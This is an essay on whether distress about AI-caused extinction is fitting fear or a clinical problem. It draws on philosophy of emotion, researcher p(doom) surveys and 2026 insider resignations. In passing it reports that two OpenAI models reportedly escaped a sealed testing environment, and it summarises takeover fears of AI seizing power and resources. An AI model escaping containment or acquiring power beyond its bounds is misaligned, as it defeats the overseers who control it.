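# Whether distress about AI catastrophe is proportionate concern or a clinical problem

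## What AI doom distress is and what the dispute is about

AI doom distress is fear, grief, dread or hopelessness about artificial intelligence killing humanity or permanently disempowering it. The term doesn't cover worry that AI will take one's job or invade one's privacy, though the same person often has both. Some people think any well-informed person would feel this distress, while others consider it a mental health problem or harm caused by reckless warnings. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, said publicly that the technology they were building might kill everyone.

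KEYT's *Parents confront a new fear* (2026), a CNN report by Brittany Shammas, describes Molly Kinder walking home in Washington, DC, after taking her children to school. She was scrolling through posts in which AI insiders warned of human extinction, and she stopped walking a block from where she had left her four-year-old. Kinder already knew the subject. She had been a researcher at Brookings, the Washington think tank, and had left to start an organisation concerned with AI and jobs. Her work was about job losses, but she said of the news about extinction, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

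A father of two toddlers gives a similar account in *Is anyone else also getting more worried about hard takeoff*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. (A hard takeoff is a sudden leap from ordinary AI to AI far beyond human ability.) He describes a "slightly visceral sense of fear" that grows with each piece of news. He reckons his children may live to 110 or much longer, so it seems to him nearly certain that they will be alive when a dangerous "Intelligence Explosion" comes. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that such fears had become a regular part of her working day, according to Coleman's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (2026). Reports like these establish that the distress exists and roughly what it is like, but not how many people have it.

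### Other worries under the same name

Counting people who are distressed about AI catastrophe is hard because the usual figures combine several worries. According to KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026), one American in four feels anxious about AI. The number comes from Thriveworks, a therapy provider, whose page on AI anxiety lists job security, privacy, climate change and "overall existential dread". The figure therefore presumably includes both people who expect to lose their jobs and people who expect human extinction.

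The word "existential" adds to the confusion because it is used in two senses. In Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*, the Irish psychologist Elaine Ryan recounts people asking "Where do I fit now?" That question is existential in the older sense, which concerns what one's life is for. Writers on AI risk use the same word for threats to human survival. When Thompson says that in her career she has "never seen an existential threat like this", she could mean either. The therapist Mark Wilkes, whom Coleman also quotes, speaks of "techistential dread", but he describes the dizziness of not knowing whether a new invention will help or hurt, a feeling that many inventions besides AI can cause.

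*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) lists increased anxiety among the effects of using AI, along with dependency and the erosion of skills. These effects are a separate subject from AI doom distress, since a person could experience all of them without worrying about the future of humanity.

Worry about jobs is worth separating from worry about extinction because a person can be right about one and wrong about the other, and the evidence for each differs. A translator can check whether her orders are falling and, if they are, retrain or save. Retraining doesn't help against extinction, so advice that steadies the translator may be useless to the father on the forum. The two worries can occur together, though. The father's post opens with mass unemployment, from artists to burger cooks, and then moves to the intelligence explosion.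 A pollster or therapist who wants to know which worry troubles a person will have to ask.

### What people fear, and how the fear became mainstream

The root of the fear is loss of control, in which AI systems more capable than people pursue ends that nobody chose and nobody can stop them. This could lead to human extinction or to permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them. Many of the warnings depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own abilities without human help. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the alarm of September 2026, predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). The fear concerns future systems. The International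 AI Safety Report of 2026 concluded that existing ones could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The Axios article also shows that people disagree widely about p(doom), the probability they assign to such a catastrophe.

None of this was new in 2026. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* says that most of the major figures in the field signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google that year to speak freely about the danger. Still, it remained mainly a specialists' worry, and few politicians would discuss it.

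In 2026, warnings about AI catastrophe became more frequent and came from people inside AI companies. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists them. In February, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The request came shortly after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sealed testing environment.

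On 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he had spent three years in research there and at its rival OpenAI, and that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that those who develop the technology "earnestly believe" it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added that executives who sounded sensible in the press were admitting their fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent and said that the company still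 had no plan for controlling a superintelligent system.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that many readers took this for "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon replied in an interview with Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That answers the charge about his own money, but not about Hubinger, who still worked there. Still, telling investors that one's employer cannot control its future product would be an odd way to attract them.

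Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar announcement of his resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's about one million. In an interview broadcast by OPB, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal attributed the difference to the severity of Coxon's claims and to his having quit the industry altogether. Lichtenberg points to the public mood, which had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience therefore helps explain why so many people became frightened in the same week, but it isn't evidence of whether their fear was justified.

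### Three questions and four people

Arguments about AI doom distress tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

1. Is the belief reasonable?
2. Does the feeling fit it?
3. Is the person ill, or badly served by the feeling?

Whether the belief is reasonable depends on the evidence and arguments about AI, on which a psychiatrist has no more authority than anyone else. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object correctly, as fear does when its object is dangerous. A feeling can therefore match a person's belief and still be unfitting if the belief is false. Questions of illness and harm are about the person's own life, including whether she sleeps, works and sees her friends, and whether the fear does her any good. A fitting emotion can still be imprudent, meaning that it does not serve the interests of the person who has it.

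Four invented people show how the answers can differ. Ruth, Daniel and Marta have read the same books and concluded, on the same grounds, that AI has about a one in ten chance of ending humanity within their lifetimes. Ruth, a chemistry teacher, explains her view if asked, votes with it in mind and sleeps well. Daniel is terrified. Most nights he wakes at four and thinks about his daughter, but he still gets up, makes her breakfast and does a full day's work. Marta is just as frightened as Daniel, but she has not worked since the spring, leaves her post unopened and no longer answers her sister's calls. Owen has no settled opinion about AI. His panic attacks began during the pandemic, centred on nuclear war when war filled the news, and now centre on AI.

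Ruth, Daniel and Marta share the same belief, so any judgment of it applies equally to all three. Yet only Marta plainly needs help. One therefore cannot infer that someone is ill because they hold the belief, or well because the belief is reasonable. Marta and Daniel also feel the same fear about the same thing, so whether the fear fits its object does not distinguish them. Marta differs from Daniel in her impairment, a marked loss of the ability to work, study, look after oneself or keep up relationships.

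Daniel is the harder case. He functions, but his fear keeps him awake, and nothing he thinks at four in the morning makes his daughter safer. His fear may be both fitting and imprudent. If the danger is as great as Ruth believes, her calm may be the response that doesn't fit, yet nobody would send her to a doctor for it. Even if AI does turn out to be terribly dangerous, Owen's panic will match the danger only by coincidence, like a smoke alarm that rings all day, so he needs treatment either way.

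People like Ruth seem to be common. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), which reports these figures, emphasizes how calmly people agree that humanity may not survive and then carry on with their daily lives. The poll is limited evidence of belief, because it is easy to tell a pollster that doom is somewhat likely. But if about half of Americans believe AI could well destroy humanity and only a quarter report any anxiety about AI, many must hold the belief without much distress. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different surveys.

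### What a diagnosis is for

A diagnosis names a pattern of trouble that clinicians have seen in many people, and its use is mostly practical. Once a doctor recognises the pattern, she can draw on what others have learned about how it usually develops and which treatments help. An insurer may refuse to pay for therapy without a diagnosis, and a university may want one before it grants a student extra time. Researchers need diagnostic categories to be sure they are studying the same problem in different places.

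For most of these purposes, it does not matter whether the patient's view of the world is correct. The main exception is delusions, where a false or groundless belief is part of what is being diagnosed. But a woman who develops a disorder after a stranger attacks her was not wrong about the attack, and treating her does not imply that she was. In the same way, a doctor who diagnosed Marta would be recording that she suffers and cannot work, and deciding what to do about it. The diagnosis would have no bearing on the odds of an AI catastrophe. The diagnostic criteria generally require a dysfunction in the person together with distress or impairment, and it is difficult to determine how they apply when the feared event could really happen.

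Outside the clinic, people also use diagnostic words to dismiss an opinion. Pathologizing means treating a belief or feeling as a symptom, sometimes instead of answering the reasons given for it. The parties to this dispute accuse each other of it.

### The main positions

Some writers consider the distress an accurate response. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, argues that the people with the most frightening forecasts have been right for ten years while the reasonable-sounding sceptics have been wrong. Even if this argument gives us reason to believe the forecasters, panicking is a further step, and Ruth has not taken it.

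Others describe the fear as a disorder. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and attributes it to an "AI psychosis factory", though he also sets out to answer Coxon's statements. But "psychosis" is a medical term for losing touch with reality, and Hamiel applies it to Coxon's opinion without mentioning whether Coxon is sleeping or able to work.

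A third group blames the people who issue the warnings. Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, describes the warnings as "psyops", or psychological operations, by the companies that sell chatbots. Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, make a much milder complaint. They worry that people will become so consumed by what might go wrong that they stop noticing what is going right.

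People with mixed views answer these questions separately. Someone may believe that the danger is real and that fear of it is fitting, but still think Marta needs treatment. Someone else may believe that the danger is largely imaginary, but think nothing is wrong with Daniel except a mistaken opinion and too little sleep.

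## When fear fits an uncertain catastrophe

Daniel's fear for his daughter can be fitting even if it does him no good, and even if a good father would not feel it. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson gave this distinction between an emotion's fit and its usefulness or morality its current form in their 2000 paper "The Moralistic Fallacy". As Yao explains, they warned against confusing the "moral propriety" of an emotion with its accuracy. The fallacy is to conclude that a feeling misrepresents the world because it is a bad feeling to have. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke, which can be funny, so that amusement fits it, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused.

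Whether fear is useful is also separate from whether it fits. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, Fritz imagines an eccentric billionaire who will pay you a thousand dollars if a very funny joke leaves you unamused. The money gives you an excellent reason not to be amused, but it doesn't make the joke less funny.

D'Arms and Jacobson also describe two ways an emotion can fail to fit. It can have the wrong shape, like anxiety about a harmless insect, or the wrong size. Fritz imagines learning of a significant chance of massive ecological disaster and feeling only the slight twinge he gets when his niece is about to stub her toe. His emotion would have the right shape but be far too small. A critic who thinks AI poses no danger is objecting to the shape of Daniel's fear, while a friend who tells Daniel he has lost all sense of proportion is objecting to its size.

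In *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, Blatter defines danger as a probability of harm to something of value, so a danger can be real even if the harm never comes. Reaching 2040 unharmed won't prove that humanity's fear in 2026 was a mistake, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't prove that the gun was empty. Fritz judges anxiety by the person's evidence and wonders whether it can be judged any other way, since nothing would be uncertain to someone who knew everything. So how fitting Daniel's fear is depends on how good his reasons are for thinking the odds are one in ten.

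Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, argues against the view that emotions represent things accurately or inaccurately. That dispute is about what it means for an emotion to be fitting. Someone can reject the comparison with true and false beliefs and still think that a charging bull merits fear.

### Fear and anxiety

In everyday speech, "fear" covers both the response to immediate danger and worry about the future. The psychologist Tracy Dennis-Tiwary told Keltner and Newman that fear is a response to a certain and present danger, while anxiety is "nervous apprehension about the uncertain future". Kurth (2018), in *The Anxious Mind*, defines anxiety as an unpleasant response to "problematic uncertainty", when a person faces a threat or challenge that may or may not materialise. Anxiety tends to make people cautious and lead them to look for information. His example is the neurosurgeon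 Henry Marsh, who decides when to stop cutting away a tumour partly by noticing that he is getting more anxious.

By these definitions, nearly all AI doom distress is anxiety, whatever people call it. If Daniel's heart pounds at four in the morning as though someone had broken into the house, his body is preparing for an immediate emergency that isn't happening, and this part of his response may be wrong even if the danger from AI is real. Kurth also separates anxiety from an anxious mood, which has no particular object and inclines a person to see threats in whatever comes along. This description fits Owen, whose panic follows the news.

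According to Fritz, Kurth holds that anxiety is fitting only if the person has reason to assess the threat further and to take steps to reduce exposure to it. Most people who are frightened of AI can do very little about it, so on this view much of their anxiety would be unfitting however grave the danger. Fritz gives a good counterexample. You are watching a child play with a toy that has about a 5 per cent chance of slipping and blinding the child in one eye, and an unbreakable transparent barrier keeps you from reaching the child. If you focused entirely on the danger and stayed perfectly calm, something would be wrong with your response, even though anxiety could not help. Helplessness may make anxiety pointless, which counts against it as a matter of prudence, but the anxiety can still be fitting.

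The nearest parallel studied is anxiety about climate change. In *Eco-anxiety*, Kurth and Pihkala (2022) argue that the studies put several emotions under one label. One widely used scale asks people whether they cry about climate change, which sounds like sadness, and whether they feel guilty about wasting energy. Kurth and Pihkala focus mainly on "practical" eco-anxiety, the unease of not knowing what to do about the threat, and they think it is valuable when people feel it at the right time and to the right extent. In experiments they cite, people made anxious by a challenging news story looked for more information, and with a more open mind, than people made angry by it. The stories were about subjects such as immigration and affirmative action, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how people respond to the prospect of extinction.

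### From a real risk to fitting fear

In his short 2007 essay *Feeling Rational*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, defends strong emotion against the popular idea that rational people are unemotional. He calls an emotion irrational if it rests on mistaken beliefs or on ways of thinking that lead to mistakes, and rational if it comes from correct beliefs or sound thinking. When an iron approaches your face, fear is irrational if you wrongly believe the iron is hot, and so is calm if you wrongly believe it is cool. Calm is therefore one emotional state among others, not the default. Yudkowsky adds that being angry or calm shouldn't change your estimate of the facts.

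The essay isn't about AI, but it is easy to apply:

1. Fear fits anything that has a real chance of doing serious harm to something of value.
2. AI has a real chance of killing or permanently disempowering everyone.
3. So fear of AI catastrophe is fitting.

Nearly all the disagreement is about the second premise, and no theory of emotion can settle that. Anyone who accepts it will find the conclusion hard to escape, because the chance of catastrophe need not be large for fear to be fitting. Fritz describes a lottery you are forced to enter. One of a thousand slips has your name on it, and if it is drawn, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety seems fitting here, and still seems fitting if there are a hundred thousand slips. A sceptic who denies that any fear of AI is fitting therefore has to treat catastrophe not just as unlikely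 but as what Fritz calls an exotic possibility, such as being murdered by Bigfoot tonight, which a sensible person simply believes won't happen.

In the comments on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that strong emotions can be appropriate but thought that bias tends to increase with their strength. If he is right, a terrified person has a reason to recheck the forecast, but not to think it false. *Rational feelings*, a later post on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, argues that asking whether a feeling is rational is ambiguous. One can treat a feeling as a statement, which may be justified or unjustified, or as something one does, which may or may not serve one's values. Yudkowsky's argument about the hot iron treats fear as a statement, so it gives Daniel no reason to think that lying awake is a good thing to do.

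Treating feelings as statements is still popular on the forum. *Generalized Hangriness* (2025) describes it as the typical stance of rationalists, as the forum's members call themselves, and adds that an emotion can be false as a statement and still contain information about something else. For example, someone who snaps at a colleague before lunch may learn that she is hungry. Owen's panic is probably also good evidence about Owen, even though it is poor evidence about AI.

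The iron example also makes the problem look simpler than it is, because the iron is close, threatens one face, and can be avoided by moving your head. An AI catastrophe is uncertain, would involve everyone, and could come at an unknown time. If the risk is real, some fear fits it, but Daniel can't work out from that how much fear is proportionate.

### What fear could be proportionate to

People who call AI doom distress proportionate, or disproportionate, seldom say what it should be in proportion to. Probability is the obvious answer. But a figure like Evan Hubinger's, of more than 10 per cent within ten years, is hard to take in without a familiar risk to set beside it. Suppose that the total is exactly 10 per cent and that the danger is the same in each of the ten years. Humanity then has a 90 per cent chance of getting through all ten, so the yearly risk *r* has to satisfy

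(1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9

which gives about 1.05 per cent a year. (Simply dividing by ten gives 1 per cent. The true figure is a little higher because the risk in later years applies only if humanity has survived the earlier ones.) According to the US National Center for Health Statistics, about 150 in every 100,000 Americans aged 25 to 34 died in 2023, or 0.15 per cent. For a young adult, then, the risk from AI would be about seven times as great as the risk from everything else combined, including overdoses, car crashes and cancer. Schoolchildren normally run a risk of only about 0.015 per cent a year, and for them it would be about seventy times as great. This may be part of the reason why so many of the frightened people in news reports are parents.

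However, the answer depends heavily on the period. Daniel puts the chance at one in ten within his lifetime. Spread evenly over fifty years, that is about 0.21 per cent a year, not much more than a thirty-year-old's risk of dying from other causes. Two people can both give their p(doom) as 10 per cent, but over different periods, so that one expects five times as much danger in the coming year as the other. The danger is also likely to be uneven. If existing systems can't take control and later ones can, most of the risk comes later. This arithmetic works for any probability, but it doesn't show which one is right.

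Even the higher figure doesn't obviously justify terror. Americans in their early sixties have about a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, and most of them carry on with their lives as usual. If fear should depend only on probability, someone who accepted Hubinger's figure would have reason to be about as afraid as a healthy 62-year-old man.

He would surely reply that extinction is much worse than the death of one man of sixty-two. It would kill his children and everyone he knows, and prevent the lives of everybody who might have been born afterwards. Badness has to count for something, but it can't be the only measure. Fritz points out that if badness alone decided when anxiety is called for, people would have to be anxious about countless catastrophes that would be appalling but are barely possible. He thinks anyone who wants a threshold should set it by some combination of how bad the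 outcome is and how probable.

The simplest approach is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of lives at stake, as an insurer would to price the risk. A 10 per cent chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to 800 million expected deaths. That number is a sensible guide to spending on prevention, but it doesn't work as a guide to feeling. A person with a gun to his head already feels close to the most terror a human body can produce. If fear had to grow in proportion to expected deaths, it would reach its limit almost at once, since even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Someone who thought doom a one-in-a-million chance and someone who thought it as likely as not would both have to be as frightened as possible, and they would have to feel the same about pandemics and nuclear war. Their fear would no longer distinguish a small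 risk from a large one, which is most of what people want from proportionate fear.

Nearness in time might also affect how much fear is fitting. Fritz imagines that someone you love is having a dangerous operation and that you won't hear the result until a minute past midnight. The odds stay the same all day, yet it seems fitting to be more anxious just before midnight than at noon. But by then the operation is over, and only the news is getting closer. There is no set time when we will learn the outcome for AI, although a new model or an alarming resignation can make it feel as if there is. For AI, nearness seems to matter mainly through probability. If a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is spread over ten years instead of fifty, the risk in each of those years is about five times as high.

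There may be no exact measure of how much fear an uncertain catastrophe warrants. Fritz, in *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like*, denies that each object merits exactly one intensity of feeling. He compares fitting emotion to choosing curtains for a room, where anything from baby blue to deep blue may match. If he is right, proportionate fear falls within a range. Someone who believed there was a one-in-ten chance of extinction and felt no more than he would about a stubbed toe would be below that range. Someone who felt for weeks as though a gunman were in the room would probably be above it. Much ordinary disagreement about how worried to be may fall within the range, with neither side in error.

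### Fitting fear that does no good

Even if Daniel's fear is within the range, it may still be bad for him, and Fritz thinks this is normal for anxiety. Anger is fitting only after someone has done wrong, and grief only after a loss, but anxiety is fitting whenever a person notices that something bad might happen. She may get cancer, her country may go to war, or a car may hit her. There are far more such possibilities than anyone could worry about and still live well, so Fritz concludes that almost nobody can feel all the anxiety that is fitting without feeling more than is prudent.

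Since anxiety is unpleasant, it needs some benefit to make up for that, and Fritz considers what the benefit might be. Often it is practical. A person who can't prevent a stock market crash can still respond to her anxiety by spreading her investments. But much anxiety is about things that nobody in the person's position can affect. Fritz disagrees with the idea that it is good for people to feel the truth about their world, however painful. A man who has just finished a book about historical atrocities, and can reliably take his mind off them, will be happier if he does and will still know what happened. Nor does Fritz think that caring about someone requires anxiety, since a drug that removed all your anxiety while you waited to hear from a loved one's surgeon wouldn't make you love that person any less.

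That last claim is the most open to doubt. Kurth imagines a woman whose mother has Alzheimer's disease and has always been terrified of nursing homes. A doctor has suggested that it may be time for one. The daughter's anxiety makes her look for alternatives, but Kurth thinks it is also admirable in itself, because it expresses how much the decision matters and how little she trusts herself to get it right. In *Be not afraid*, Paytas (2021) takes nearly the opposite view of fear. He argues that a fearless person has less inner conflict and acts on her values more reliably, and he denies that a fear is beyond criticism merely because it is accurate about the danger. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the daughter still has a hard choice to make and her anxiety is part of making it well, whereas Ruth has already decided how AI should affect her vote and would gain little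 by also being frightened.

Daniel has no such choice to make at four in the morning. His fear may once have been useful, if it led him to read about AI and form a view. Whether it should also affect his savings or career is a separate question. On Fritz's account, he can now wish to be rid of the fear without having to believe that the danger has shrunk.

### Whether fear has to be constant

Some people who believe AI is a constant danger worry that they are too calm about it. One commenter on LessWrong was concerned about not "freaking out enough", reasoning that anyone who really believed in the risk would feel it strongly, so calm might be a sign of self-deception. The commenter tried picturing the catastrophe, to see whether an emotion came or something seemed false, and felt a quiet, meditative sadness more than panic. The commenter came to think that a threat that won't arrive within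 minutes shouldn't set off a fight-or-flight response, which is roughly Dennis-Tiwary's distinction between fear and anxiety.

The commenter was right not to treat panic as a test of sincerity. Fritz describes someone too exhausted to be moved by a horrifying tragedy, although he is vividly convinced that it merits great distress. His belief is genuine even though he doesn't feel that distress. What people would bet on, or what they say when they have nothing to gain, is a better test of whether they believe AI is dangerous.

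It is harder to say whether calm is a mistake. In his earlier paper, Fritz held that failing to feel a fitting emotion is always a mistake. He later allowed exceptions. A cupboard with a sleek door merits a little pleasure, but a person who looks at it and feels nothing has made no mistake. The same may be true of a careless error that costs $2.50 in bank fees. In such cases the range of fitting intensities includes zero, so it is fitting to feel the emotion or to feel nothing. When a wildfire is close to one's home, the range starts well above zero, so feeling nothing is a mistake.

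A one-in-ten chance of extinction is plainly comparable to the wildfire. In Fritz's view, someone who believed in that risk, had it clearly in mind and felt nothing would be responding wrongly. For someone who put the chance at one in a million, either brief unease or indifference might be appropriate. So whether the absence of fear is a mistake depends on what the person has reason to believe about the risk.

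Whether Ruth's calm is a mistake also depends on whether she is thinking about AI catastrophe at the time. What Fritz calls apathy is a response to something one has in view, which is different from simply having no feeling about it, as rocks and trees do. When Ruth is showing a class how to titrate an acid, she is thinking about the acid, so she isn't being apathetic about AI. A selfish man might abuse this distinction by taking care never to think about racial injustice, so that it never distresses him, and Fritz is reluctant to say that he thereby escapes criticism. But Ruth has read the books and come to a view. If she feels some dread when she thinks about AI catastrophe, it is no mistake for her to be calm the rest of the day and sleep well.

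The dread might fittingly fade for good, even if the danger remains. The philosopher Oded Na'aman argues that grief can rightly fade even though the loss remains as great as ever. Fritz doubts that anxiety generally works this way, citing the person waiting for news at midnight. His doubt seems weaker for a danger that people may face for decades. Someone who has thought about nuclear war for forty years presumably needn't feel the same dread each time that she felt at twenty.

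### The case against matching one's mood to the world

Nate Soares, who has worked with Yudkowsky on the risks of AI for many years, thinks people should stop trying to match their mood to the state of the world. He writes that many people seem to have an internal "grim-o-meter" and feel obliged to keep it accurate. They become a little grimmer when they hear about an earthquake, and feel guilty if the grimness passes too soon. He thinks they got the idea from films, in which a detective grows grimmer as a kidnapped child's danger increases.

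Soares objects that a person can feel only a few degrees of grimness, perhaps seven to twelve, while the world contains billions of lives and an enormous possible future, so there is no honest way to match one to the other. If people set their grimness by everything at stake, it would stay at the maximum until humanity was safe. If they set it by the normal ups and downs of human affairs, it would rise and fall with distant events that have no bearing on their day. Soares thinks grimness is meant to help people when the work in front of them gets hard, and that they should put it away when they have the chance to rest. They can look squarely at the bad things in the world, feel a cold resolve to change them, and then enjoy a picnic.

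Most of this concerns prudence. Permanent grimness is neither fun nor useful, but that, like the billionaire's money, is no evidence that it doesn't fit. The point about the settings also bears on fit, because it is a reason to doubt that fear could ever represent the scale of a catastrophe, and it agrees with the arithmetic of expected deaths. Soares seems right on both counts about a person's standing mood.

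The strongest reply is that a gauge which responds only to the task at hand can't show that it is the wrong task. Kurth describes John Woolman, a clerk in colonial America who became an abolitionist. Woolman's employer sold an enslaved woman and told him to write the bill of sale. The task was easy, so a man whose feelings followed only the difficulty of his work would have written the document without unease. Woolman wrote it, but he was so troubled by what it did that he told his employer and the buyer there and then that he thought slavery inconsistent with Christianity. An engineer at an AI company, or a legislator with a bill to vote on, might need the same sensitivity to the effects of their work.

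Woolman's unease made him question what he was doing. Soares, who wants people to keep their resolve, could answer that resolve would have worked as well, but resolve helps people pursue an aim they already have. So it seems right for people to let the state of the world affect their feelings when they have something to decide. Soares's advice is best suited to the time between decisions, when Woolman's story gives no reason to keep the unease going.

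## How disagreement about the risk affects what counts as excessive fear

Anyone who calls a person's fear of AI catastrophe excessive must be comparing it with some estimate of the danger, even if they have never put a number on it. The same fear would seem far out of proportion to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand, and restrained to someone who puts it at one in three. Experts disagree almost as widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of p(doom), the probability of catastrophe, from three researchers who shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI: 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, 20 per cent from Yoshua Bengio, and less than 0.01 per cent from Yann LeCun.

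### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The figure people quote most often comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All of the researchers had published at leading AI venues. The team asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

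The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answered 1, 2, 5, 10 and 63 per cent, their median would be 5 and their mean 16.2, as in the survey. The median shows the typical researcher's opinion, but the mean is the figure to use for someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right.

A 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower estimates. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions.

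The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now questions a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The newest results on catastrophe, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, date from May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. It asked for separate forecasts for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant (slow progress) and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks (rapid progress). The median expert answered:

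| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures can't directly replace the 5 per cent from 2023. A catastrophe that killed one person in ten would leave more than seven billion alive, so the chance of extinction should be lower than the table shows. But the figures also exclude permanent disempowerment without mass death.

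Headlines often leave out such differences. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that 272 experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities, or doing mass harm that could kill millions, within five years. A frightened reader may take this as a one-in-five chance of extinction, but a disaster that killed five million people would fall far short of even the institute's threshold of about 800 million deaths.

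*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the newest large survey of AI researchers, which 4,260 of them answered in the summer of 2024. The survey asked what one thing most worried them about AI, but did not ask for probabilities. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. This is compatible with the 2023 results, since a researcher can put extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about something she thinks nearly certain. But it suggests that few researchers feel as Daniel does.

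O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking for probabilities at all. They think it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took the "AI-doomer" point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that every respondent answered two of four differently worded questions and that the medians were all 5 or 10 per cent. That is good evidence that the exact wording mattered little. But all four questions mentioned extinction, so the reply doesn't show what researchers would have said unprompted.

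### What insiders said in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement mentioned earlier, employees of AI companies wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories saw a real risk of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They gave no odds, but several insiders did after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites higher figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, who said about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 per cent within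 three years. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

These people know more than most about what the companies are building. But they chose to speak, and colleagues who thought the risk negligible had little reason to say so that week. The estimates also aren't directly comparable, because Irving gave no time period and Williams assumed there would be no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought a slowdown had a 50 per cent chance of happening and would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35 per cent.

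Official bodies have been more reserved. The International AI Safety Report's reassurance about loss of control covers only existing systems. In June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The order shows that officials took some danger seriously, but it doesn't give a probability of extinction.

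Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent might well agree with them, so support for a slowdown does not show that a person thinks catastrophe is likely.

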